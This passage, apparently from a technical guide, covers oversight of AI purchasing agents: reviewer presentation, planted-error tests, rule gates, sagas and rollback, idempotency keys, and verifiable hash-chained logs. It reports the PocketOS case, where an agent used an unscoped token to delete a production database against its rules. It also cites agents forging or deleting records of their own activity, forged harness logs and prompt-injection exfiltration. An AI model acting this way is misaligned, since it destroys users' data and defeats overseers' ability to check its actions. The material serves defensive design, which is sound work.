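Participants who set rules chose "ask" 81% of the time, which postponed the decision. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among participants who decided on every action. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so assignment was not fully random. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of a policy of simply asking a manager about every difficult case.

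People may not notice that their review is poor. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people that users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. For the termination notice, checking whether the company had agreed to the later delivery dates would be more useful than a generic check of whether the letter reads well.

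### What a reviewer needs to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how the presentation of a request affects decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of supplier invoices. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but a prompt injection has led the agent to put the individual invoice rows in it.

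Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four versions:

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
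| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference from the full log runs from 19.7 points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either version. In a real company, far fewer than half of requests would be bad, which could make reviewers less alert.

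For contract 117, the request to the reviewer could look like this:

| Part | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Clause | The exact termination clause, with a link to the signed page |
| Change | The final notice, its recipient and the date on which it ends the contract |
| Consequence | "Deliveries stop. If a court finds that the breach was not material, we may owe damages. We cannot withdraw the notice on our own once the supplier receives it." |
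| Evidence | The promised and actual delivery dates, any warning sent, and the supplier's replies, each with a link |
| Missing | "No record of whether purchasing agreed to the later dates" |

Like the gate, the software that prepares this request should read the company's records directly. It should also tie the approval to the exact notice, as RevGuard does with edits. A wrong summary could mislead the reviewer, so Hossain and colleagues insist on linking to the evidence and showing what is missing.

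### Test reviewers with planted errors

An operator can't easily measure the miss rate by checking actions that the judge approved. In the supplier example, the judge approves about 37 actions a day, and only about one in 470 is wrong. An operator who rechecked ten a day would find one error about every nine weeks.

Planting known errors is much faster. To test the judge, the operator gives it copies of real actions with one mistake added, such as a termination notice based on a delivery that arrived on time. To test staff, the operator adds similar cases to the flags they review. The software must never run a planted action, even if a reviewer approves it. In Anthropic's experiment, the vendor changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the altered text had no effect.

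With two planted cases a week, the company would have 50 after about six months. If staff caught 40 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. That is precise enough to distinguish this rate from the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, but not to detect a small decline.

Planted errors can also show how much checking a model reviewer needs. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how well a reviewer running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 found defects in another model's drafts. The reviewer caught none with no lookups in the source material, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine, each based on 25 defective drafts. When it could choose how much to check, it almost always checked nothing or everything, depending on the error rate it had been told. Under the costs in its prompt, checking became worthwhile at an error rate of 4.5%. The purchasing agent's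 error rate is 2%, so a similar reviewer might not check anything. The operator should therefore specify which records the judge must read for each type of action.

### Let the model extract facts or let it decide

Many difficult decisions include simple questions, such as whether the company sent a warning. A system can restrict the model to answering those questions and leave the decision to fixed rules. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, use this design against prompt injection:

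1. Before deployment, a language model proposes rules based on tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and known attacks.
2. A solver looks for any combination of facts in which the rules would violate a stated safety requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. People review the result.
3. When the agent proposes an action, ordinary software fills in the facts it can read directly. A model fills in others from a fixed list of answers, such as whether a value came from an untrusted source.
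4. The fixed rules allow or block the action.

AgentDyn is a benchmark whose tasks require agents to follow some outside information while ignoring planted instructions. On it, attacks succeeded between 3.6% and 11.1% of the time without ActGov and at most 0.7% of the time with it. Qwen3.6-flash still completed 66.7% of ordinary tasks, but DeepSeek-v4-pro's completion rate fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10.0% with rules developed for a different benchmark, so a company would have to develop the rules on its own contract work. The solver also can't check whether the model extracted a fact correctly.

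*Think Before You Act* (2026) lets a model make more of the decision, through a "decision gate" called JevAct. Ordinary code checks facts in the records, and a separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the user asked for a cancellation. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less, then combines the answers with a fixed rule. If the action fails the check, the agent gets feedback and can revise it.

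On telecom support tasks, all eight agents tested became more reliable. The share of tasks completed in all three attempts rose from 39.5% to 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 74.6% to 82.5% for the newer Claude Opus 5.5. But the improvement disappeared in a test with a different model playing the customer. On airline tasks, four agents improved on this measure and two got worse.

The code checks probably accounted for much of the benefit. In a single run of the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 50% without JevAct, 57% with only the model's questions, 68% with only the code checks, and 72% with both. For another agent, asking it to reconsider every change helped as much as the full system. Of 101 wrong actions in a development set, 42 broke none of the rules the questions checked, because the questions covered the company's policy but not the customer's request.

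These results don't show which design is better, since ActGov's main test measured resistance to attacks and JevAct's measured success on ordinary tasks. But JevAct has a serious weakness for binding actions, because after two failed checks it runs the agent's next proposal unchecked. A contract system should send that proposal to a person instead.

Neither design can determine whether the breach of contract 117 is material, but fixed rules can specify who should decide. A model can search the emails for a warning and any agreement to later delivery dates, while ordinary software calculates the delays. If the contract requires a warning and there is none, the rules reject the notice. Otherwise, including when the model can't find an answer, they send the draft and the evidence to a named employee, who can ask a lawyer before ending the contract.

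## Make actions reversible, or delay those that are not

In the supplier example, about one wrong action a week still gets past the gate, the judge and the staff. An employee can correct a wrong price in the company's own database in a minute, but if the agent wrongly sends a notice of non-renewal, the supplier may already have promised its capacity to another customer. The operator should therefore work out in advance which actions the company can take back, and delay the others.

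### Four classes of effect

| Class | The supplier agent's actions | How the company can undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Internal drafts | Drafting a notice; calculating the next price | Discard the draft |
| Database changes | Recording a new price; updating the monthly total | Roll back before saving, or save a corrected version afterwards |
| Messages that can be withdrawn | An order the supplier hasn't accepted; a payment scheduled for Friday | Withdraw it in time |
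| Acts that stand once done | A delivered notice; an accepted price; an executed payment | Only by a compensating action, often with the other party's consent |

Some actions can be reversed only for a limited time. The company can cancel Friday's payment until the bank executes it, but after that it usually has to ask the supplier to return the money. It can often withdraw an order until the supplier accepts it, although in some countries an offer is binding for a period. Deleting the only copy of an amendment is irreversible from the start, even though it looks like any other database change.

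The company can sometimes make an action easier to undo. In a pattern called try-confirm-cancel, a request is tentative until the sender confirms it. For example, a supplier could reserve 1,000 parts for 24 hours and release them if the company doesn't confirm. The framework agreement with each supplier is a good place to arrange this.

### All or nothing within one database

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The price change for contract 117 might look like this:

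`BEGIN;`
`UPDATE contracts SET unit_price = 10.30, version = 9 WHERE id = 117 AND version = 8;`
`INSERT INTO price_history VALUES (117, 10.00, 10.30);`
`COMMIT;`

If the server crashes before the commit, the database discards both changes when it restarts. After the commit, both survive a crash. Other programs normally don't see the new price until the commit. If a version conflict stops the `UPDATE`, the software must roll back the whole transaction, or the price history will show an increase that never happened.

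These guarantees cover only the database, which can undo its own changes but can't retrieve a sent email. In two-phase commit, a coordinator has several systems prepare a change, then has them commit it once all have confirmed they are ready. But a system that has confirmed may have to wait if the coordinator fails, and a supplier's mail server doesn't take part in the protocol.

### Sagas and compensating actions

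A saga divides a long job into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs each step with a compensating action. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published the method in 1987. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply it to language-model agents. If the steps are T1 to Tn and their compensating actions are C1 to Cn, a failure at step j leads to this sequence:

`T1, T2, ..., Tj fails, Cj-1, ..., C2, C1`

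Suppose the index has risen by 4%, and the supplier of contract 117 announces the permitted increase to 10.30 euros. The agent's job has three steps:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Amend the price in the contract database to 10.30 | Change it back to 10.00 |
| T2 | Notify the supplier that the company accepts 10.30 | Send a message withdrawing the acceptance |
| T3 | Change the price in the payment system to 10.30 | Change it back to 10.00 |

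The payment system rejects T3 because the supplier's account is locked for an audit. The saga runs C2 and then C1. Both of the company's systems then show 10.00 again.

The supplier, however, now has an acceptance and a message withdrawing it. It was entitled to the increase anyway, so it will charge 10.30. If the payment system pays only 10.00, the company will underpay by 300 euros on every 1,000 units. In this case it's better to keep the new price and retry T3 once someone has unlocked the account. It would have been better still to update the payment system before notifying the supplier, because a failure would then have affected only the company's own records. Steps that the company can't undo should come last where possible.

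Compensation has other limits. Between T1 and C1, another program may have read the price of 10.30 and placed an order based on it. A supplier that has seen the company agree to a concession will still know that the company was willing to make it, even if the company later withdraws. If the agent withdraws a correct notice for contract 117 by mistake and someone notices on 1 February, it will be too late to send a new one. Compensation may also involve a charge, as in Chang and Geng's travel example, where compensating for a flight booking means cancelling it and paying the airline's fee.

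The compensating action needs the same care as the original. C1 should change only the price, because restoring the whole old record could erase a colleague's correction. A compensating action must also be within the agent's authority. The supplier agent may place orders but not cancel them, so the operator must either add cancellation to its list of permitted acts or name an employee to do it. If a compensating action fails, the software should retry it and then alert that employee.

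Chang and Geng tested four models in March 2025 on planning problems, such as coordinating guests' travel and errands before a wedding. After a traffic alert at 1:00 pm, DeepSeek R1 planned for a driver to leave for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. The SagaLLM system is meant to prevent such mistakes by keeping completed actions in a permanent log outside the model. It also saves the details needed to cancel an action later, such as confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines. An operator can do the same without adopting the rest of the system.

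The evidence for SagaLLM is weak. The paper compares example schedules and gives no success rates, and its tests cancelled no real bookings. One of the standard models, GPT-o1, also found a workable schedule after the alert. All four models are now old.

### Hold outside effects until the whole job passes

Sagas repair a job after its steps have taken effect. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that instead holds the effects back until it has checked the whole job:

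1. The agent changes a temporary copy of the files. It can read its own changes, but nobody else sees them.
2. Messages and other outside actions go into an "effect outbox", which records the recipient, the content and the data it came from.
3. When the job is ready, software checks the file changes and the waiting messages together.
4. If they pass, Cordon saves the files and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards the copy and cancels the messages.

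The third step can catch problems that are not visible in any single call. For example, an agent might read the highest price the company would accept, summarise the company's negotiating position, and draft an email to the supplier. Each call is permitted, but the email would disclose the limit. Because Cordon records that the email's content came from a confidential file, it can block the message even if the agent rewords the limit in the summary.

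The researchers wrote 45 risky jobs and ran them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Strategies modelled on existing defences prevented it in 14, while Cordon prevented it in all 45. Cordon's rules cover the kinds of risk tested, so the result shows that the design works on those kinds but is weaker evidence about unexpected ones. On ordinary tasks, Cordon made little difference to success rates: 90.0% compared with 87.5% on one benchmark, and 100% with and without it on another.

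In 15 trials of scripted failures, Cordon's median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, a figure that covers only local files. Rollback left no unwanted changes, and the interrupted job could continue in every trial. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, and no job could continue. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 of the 15 trials.

The main drawback is the wait for approval. When the researchers approved every request, an average job took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, or 22.7% longer. The paper's headline claim that Cordon makes jobs about a quarter faster excludes this wait. Cordon did reduce language-model use, partly because it stopped some risky jobs early.

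Cordon can't recall a released message or hold back an effect it doesn't detect, such as one caused by an unsupported plug-in. In the price change for contract 117, it would hold the email until the checks were complete. But the payment system could still fail after the email was sent, so the order of release matters here too.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies similar ideas to data analysis. Its agent works in short cycles of exploring, running code and validating the result. If validation fails, the system discards the attempt, keeps it out of the agent's memory and tries again. The agent performed 10.6% better than the best existing agents on data-analysis benchmarks. This supports retrying work that stays inside the system, but the benchmarks did not test whether an agent can take back an order or a notice. Validation also relies partly on the model's confidence in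 its own output, which is a poor basis for releasing a payment.

### Rolling several systems back to the same point

A purchasing job may change a contract database, a payment system and a mailbox. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) points out that engineers know how to restore each kind of system separately, but restoring all of them to the same logical point is an open problem.

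Suppose the agent pays an invoice at 8:00 and corrupts several records at 9:00. The company restores the contract database to its state at 8:59, but it can only restore the payment system to its latest copy, from 2:00. The contract database now shows the invoice as paid, while the payment system shows it as open. The bank has already sent the money, and restoring the company's systems doesn't reverse the payment. If the agent relies on the payment system, it will pay the invoice again.

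Mraz and colleagues propose giving each task an identifier that every system it touches would record. Software could then find and reverse that task's changes without disturbing others. It would also need a record of what other tasks had read, since an order based on a corrupted price is itself wrong. The proposal depends on outside services accepting these identifiers. Until they do, a company has to compare its records with the bank's and the suppliers' after every restore, before the agent resumes work.

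Few researchers have worked on reversal. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only restore an agent's memory or undo part of a workflow, so even fewer than 27 can reverse an outside effect, such as a payment. The survey isn't exhaustive and covers research more than commercial products, but an operator shouldn't assume that an agent framework supports reversal.

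### Duplicate actions after a timeout

The agent tries to pay an invoice for 1,000 units at 10.30 euros each, or 10,300 euros in total. After 30 seconds, the payment service still hasn't replied. Either the payment failed, or it succeeded and the reply got lost. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice, for a total of 20,600 euros, but if it doesn't, the supplier may get nothing.

The solution is to make the request idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Some actions already are. Setting the price to 10.30 twice still gives 10.30, whereas raising it by 3% twice gives 10.61 and exceeds the cap. Tools should set values instead of increasing them.

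A payment needs an idempotency key, a label that identifies the intended action. The agent's software sends a key such as `pay-117-invoice-2041` with the request. The payment service saves the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the saved result without paying again. It should reject a request that reuses a key with a different amount. The service must keep each key for as long as a retry is possible.

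Mraz and colleagues suggest deriving the key from the task's identifier, which works if the same task retries. But if the agent crashes and a new task picks up the invoice, the key will be different and the service will pay again. *Agent Mesh* describes this weakness in its own platform, where the same content in two transactions received two identifiers. The key should instead come from the invoice number for payments and from the internal purchase request for orders. An order key based only on the supplier and quantity would block a legitimate second order for another 1,000 units.

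If the bank or supplier doesn't support keys, the software should search for the earlier action before retrying. For example, it can check the bank's records for a payment with that invoice number. If the result is unclear, an employee should decide whether to retry.

*Agent Mesh* covers 147 incidents. In one, an agent made the same call 54 times in 11 minutes. Every call succeeded, so no alarm based on errors could have stopped it, and the loop ended only when a person shut down the run. In another, 21 events from six runs of the same job built up in a log that the platform's cleanup didn't cover. A test that expected one event found three, so a correctly written component kept failing.

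The platform's developers couldn't attach keys to every action in advance, because the agents composed their actions as they worked. They have proposed a ledger that recognises repeated effects, but haven't built it. The incidents all come from one platform, and its own team diagnosed them, so they don't show how common duplicates are elsewhere. Keys are easier to use with the purchasing agent, because it takes only a few kinds of binding action and the operator can define a key for each. The operator should also stop identical calls after a few repetitions, even if they succeed. When the system suppresses a duplicate, the operator should make sure the agent is told, because an agent that gets only an error message may look for another way to pay.

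### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the account of Crane, the company's founder. The agent was working in a test environment when it found credentials that didn't match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that Crane had created for managing web addresses, but that also allowed deletions. It used the token to make a single request, which took nine seconds and deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume.

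The agent's instructions prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent cited this rule and wrote that it had guessed. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused the action, but the incident shows that the written rule didn't prevent the action.

The most recent backup PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars whose bookings no longer existed in the system. Crane spent the day helping rental companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

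Crane announced on Sunday that the deleted data had been recovered. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive said the recovery took 30 minutes from the time he got in touch with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the data came back apparently in full. Accounts based only on Crane's first post, which came before the recovery, overstate the permanent loss.

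Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, but the deletion had made backups look unavailable in the customer's interface. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, while the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, but Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that the setup process didn't make the choice clear.

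Railway knew about the missing delay. On 13 April, another customer deleted the wrong volume through the same interface and asked for help. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to the dashboard. The thread doesn't mention an AI agent. A careless person could cause the same loss, so the safeguard has to work whether a person or an agent sends the request.

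**Delayed deletion.** Railway now also delays volume deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). That may be too short for a company that doesn't work weekends, because a contract deleted at 5:00 pm on Friday could be recovered only until 5:00 pm on Sunday. Thirty days would be safer for contract files, which take up little space. The agent must not have permission to shorten the delay.

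The software should show clearly that a deletion is pending. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes deleting volumes, seeing them still listed, concluding that the deletion had failed, and repeating the command. An agent could easily do the same. A reply such as "scheduled for deletion on 3 May, restorable until then" would prevent the confusion.

PocketOS got its data back because Railway had copies elsewhere. The purchasing company should keep its own copy of the contract database in another account, using credentials that the agent and its host system can't read. The older the copy, the more actions staff would have to reconstruct from bank statements and emails after a loss. With 40 binding actions a day, a copy from the previous night would miss at most about 40, while a three-month-old copy would miss about 2,500.

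**Restore drills.** A backup is useful only if someone can find it and restore it. Once a quarter, an employee should restore the contract database on a separate system, check that all 1,200 contracts are there, and compare a sample with the signed texts. The employee should also record how long the whole process took. At PocketOS, the final restoration took half an hour, but reaching that point took about two days.

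Later incidents suggest that newer models still need this safeguard. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season.

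### Delay notices and large commitments

The same kind of delay can protect actions that cannot be undone. Suppose the company wants the notice for contract 117 to go out on Friday, 22 January 2027, a week before the last working day. The agent submits the final text on Wednesday, and the software holds it for two working days. The head of purchasing gets a message with the notice and a way to cancel it. Before sending the notice, the software runs the gate again, because someone may have corrected the record or agreed to an extension in the meantime.

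A delay is useful only if someone reviews the waiting actions, and the operator has to decide what happens if nobody responds. The notice for contract 117 should go out once it has passed all checks, because missing the deadline would renew the contract. An unusually large order should lapse, since the company can place it again the next day. Routine payments can usually wait until shortly before their due date, which gives staff time to stop them at no extra cost.

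Holding all 40 daily actions for two days would leave about 80 in the queue, and staff would soon stop reading them. The operator should delay only actions that are hard to undo and large enough to matter, and let the agent correct its own drafts and database fields immediately.

### Blockchain programs

Some companies pay through smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. If any part of a call to such a program fails, the network discards all the changes, although the sender usually still pays a fee. But once the network has confirmed a successful call, no bank or administrator can cancel it. Quoine could cancel trades on its own exchange, but a public blockchain normally has no operator with that power. The company gets its money back only if the recipient returns it or the program includes a refund function.

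The protection therefore has to come before the payment. The company's software can simulate the call on a copy of the blockchain's current state and compare the balances before and after. If the intended payment to a supplier is 10,300 euros but the simulation shows 103,000 euros leaving the account, the software blocks the call. The state may change between the simulation and the real call, and an attacker can write a program that behaves differently in a simulation. The call should therefore include conditions, such as a maximum amount and an expiry time, and fail if they are not met.

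Caps limit the loss when a simulation misses something. The program that holds the company's money should enforce them, because the agent or an attacker with its key could bypass a cap in the agent's software. The company should also keep only a small balance in that program. If the program holds one week's payments, a single mistake can't cost more than that.

A time lock makes a payment wait for a fixed period after the agent requests it. During that time, an employee with a separate key can cancel it. A company could let up to 5,000 euros a day go out immediately and hold everything above that for three days. An attacker who took over the agent on a Saturday morning could then steal at most 10,000 euros by Sunday night, and staff could cancel the held payments on Monday. Changes to the cap, the delay or the cancellation key must go through the same time lock, because otherwise the attacker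 could raise the cap first.

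## Keep a log that others can verify

Suppose the company sends its notice of non-renewal for contract 117 on 22 January 2027. In April, the supplier claims that the notice was invalid because nobody at the company had approved it. The company needs a record of what the agent did and on whose authority. It also has to show that nobody changed the record after the dispute began, because the supplier has no reason to trust a file the company could have edited.

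### What one entry must contain

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log in which each entry has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the rules that applied, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent had used, the software versions, and any other agent that delegated the task. The log omits the model's reasoning, partly because its form differs between models and some providers may forbid customers to log it.

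For the notice under contract 117, the entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry 9,214, written on 22 January 2027 at 10:02:18 | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Mandate version 2, renewed on 14 December 2026; permits notices of non-renewal | Register of authorities |
| Contract | 117, version 9; expires 31 March 2027; notice period 60 days; hash of the signed text | Contract database |
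| Proposed call | `send_notice(contract = 117, type = "non-renewal", to = "S-0412")`, with the hash of the notice | Gate |
| Gate result | Allowed on 20 January and again on 22 January; rule set version 14; last permitted day 30 January | Gate |
| Approver | Head of purchasing, 21 January, 09:12; signature covers the recipient and the hash of the notice | Approval system |
| Effect | Supplier's mail server accepted the notice at 10:02:17; hash of the sent text matches | Mail server |
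| Model and prompt | Model version of 18 November 2026; prompt version 31; tool definitions version 12 | Software that runs the agent |
| Previous entry | Hash of entry 9,213 | Log |

The contract version shows which terms the gate used. If someone later corrects the notice period, an auditor can still see that the record listed 60 days when the notice went out. Staff can use the model and prompt versions to compare the agent's behaviour before and after an update.

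The entry also needs the call's arguments. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a September 2026 draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, requires a log to include the requested action but does not require details such as the recipient. A log that met only this minimum would show that the agent sent a notice, but not to whom.

Separate fields make the log much easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check that had applied to a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one.

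The software should write one log entry before it sends a notice and another afterwards. If it crashes in between, staff can see from the first entry that the notice may have gone out. The software should also log rejected calls and cancelled messages, since a series of rejections may be the first sign of an attack.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before it:

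`hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, hash of entry n−1)`

H is a public function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into 32 bytes. Anyone can calculate it, but there is no known practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Here are three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price of contract 117 set to 10.30 euros | 0000 | 7c1e |
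| 2 | Order for 1,000 units | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Delivery date agreed: 20 November | a94b | 3df0 |

Suppose an employee later changes the order in entry 2 to 100 units, to support a claim that the supplier delivered too much. An auditor who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets 52d8 instead of a94b. The employee can replace a94b with 52d8, but entry 3 still contains a94b as the previous hash, so the chain is broken there.

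If the employee corrects entry 3 as well, it gets a new hash, and so does every entry after it. At the speed Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for writing entries, a program could rebuild a chain of 10,000 entries in about half a second. The new chain passes every internal check, and only someone who kept the old hash 3df0 can tell that it is different.

The last entry in a hash chain is the weakest point because no later entry contains its hash. The researchers edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain revealed the changes at nine positions, but not at the last entry.

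### How a Merkle tree proves a single entry

To check one entry in a hash chain, an outsider needs all the entries after it as well. The company can't give the supplier of contract 117 a log that contains other suppliers' prices. A Merkle tree solves this by combining the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. For four entries with the hashes h1 to h4:

`A = H(h1, h2)`
`B = H(h3, h4)`
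`root = H(A, B)`

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the supplier that entry plus h4 and A. The supplier calculates h3 from the entry, then B from h3 and h4, then the root from A and B. If the result matches the root the company published earlier, the entry was in the log at that time. The supplier sees only hashes of the other entries.

In a log of four entries, a proof needs two hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so the proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, measured a proof of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, which is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. At 40 binding actions a day, with one entry for each, the purchasing agent would fill such a log in about a year. A second year would add only 32 bytes to the proof. Zhang also cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of 3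 kilobytes.

### Why someone else must hold the root

Neither structure prevents the company from rebuilding the whole log, because it can calculate a new root as easily as a new chain. It could also keep two consistent logs and show one to the supplier and the other to its auditor. When Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated this kind of fork, the chain and the tree never detected it. Comparing the logs with a root stored outside the system detected it in all ten tests.

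Storing a root where the operator can't change it is called anchoring. The company has several options:

- **A timestamping service** signs the root together with the time. Both sides have to trust the service.
- **A transparency log** is a public list to which its operator can only add entries. Others can check that it stays consistent.
- **A blockchain** stores the root without any service that the two sides must agree on first.

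A supplier or auditor can also just receive the root by email every evening.

Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is most useful in disputes between parties that never agreed on a neutral service. The purchasing company can name a timestamping service in its framework agreement with each supplier, so it probably doesn't need a blockchain.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a proposal without experiments, explains that anchoring shows only that a record existed in a certain form no later than the time of the anchor. A compromised system could suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute. The company also has to keep the entry itself, because nobody can recover a lost entry from its hash.

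If the company anchors the root every evening, someone who takes over the system at 4 pm can rewrite everything logged since the previous evening. Brömme recommends anchoring high-impact events immediately and grouping routine ones. For the purchasing agent, that would mean anchoring each notice immediately and everything else daily. Someone outside the company should also check for missing anchors, since an operator who wants to alter the log could delay one.

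### An unaltered log can still be incomplete

All of these methods protect entries already in the log. They can't detect an action that was never logged, or an entry that was false from the start.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents. An agent's harness is the software that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of a harness called aider and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs because the harness calculated the hashes over its own false entries.

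A second log, kept outside the harness, exposed all 28. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program started and every file changed. Software then compared the two logs. Anything only in the outside log was an omission from the harness's log, and anything only in the harness's log was an invention or alteration.

This was the easiest test, since the researchers knew what was false. In a harder one, they set the comparison rules before making 84 new runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The software found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It also found a fault the researchers had not planted. SWE-agent, a popular harness, rejected any reply in which the model sent several tool calls at once, and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. Records from 19 of its 28 runs were incomplete for this or a similar reason, though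 each looked complete.

Careful reading was no substitute for a second log. Three language models and a panel of people tried to spot single changes in 115 records:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

The researchers had revised the changes until another model could not pick out the altered copies, so clumsier forgeries would be easier to spot. The tasks were also programming jobs of at most seven minutes. But the result doesn't depend much on the kind of work, since a reader with only one account has nothing to compare it with. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a log that an outsider could check independently.

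In another test, a model that knew the rules tried to add 100 false entries. The original check passed 35 of them, all of which repeated a genuine sentence from the same record. A stricter check, which counts each outside record only once, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. The purchasing company needs the same rule, or one bank transfer could appear to confirm two entries for the same payment.

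In the other test, software changed a failed test result to "passed" before it reached the model or the message log, so the message log contained the false result too. The outside log still revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change, because it had separately recorded how the test program ended. A company should therefore record effects where they happen. For the purchasing agent, that means recording notices at the mail server and payments at the bank.

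An agent can also bypass a log by accident. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks and logs tool calls on a separate machine. When two agent systems kept their own built-in tools for files, commands and web access, the model used those instead of the gateway, so the log had no entry for those actions. To prevent this, the operator can remove the built-in tools, block every network route except the gateway, and keep passwords only on the gateway.

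An agent could also tamper with its log deliberately. Brömme cites an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research into a 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents tried to forge, edit or delete records of their own activity. The purchasing agent should have no write access to the second log.

### What a log can prove and what it can't

A company might assure its suppliers that "a person approves every notice our agent sends". Zhao argues that nobody can check such a claim until the company specifies four things: the policy, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the supplier example, this could be:

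| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Policy | Version 3: before each notice, a named employee approves its exact text and recipient |
| Actions and period | All notices the agent sent to suppliers from 1 January to 31 March 2027 |
| Records and writers | Agent's log; approvals, written by a separate approval system; deliveries, written by the mail server |
| Decision rule | Supported, contradicted or undecidable |

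A single unapproved notice contradicts the claim that every notice was approved. If the mail server recorded a notice from the agent and the approval system has no approval for it, an auditor doesn't need to check the other notices. This holds only if the approval records for the relevant period are complete. If a failed storage migration erased them, the missing approval may have existed, and the verdict is "undecidable".

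Supporting the claim is much harder, as Zhao shows by comparing two possible histories:

1. The agent sends notices A and B, both approved, and logs both.
2. The agent sends A, B and an unapproved notice C, but logs only A and B.

The agent's log is identical in both histories. An auditor who sees only this log can't call the claim supported, because that would be wrong in the second history, or contradicted, because that would be wrong in the first. Hash chains, signatures and anchors don't help, since the entries for A and B are genuine and unchanged in both. A log written only by the agent's side can therefore help prove a violation, but proving that there was none requires a record from someone else that would have included C.

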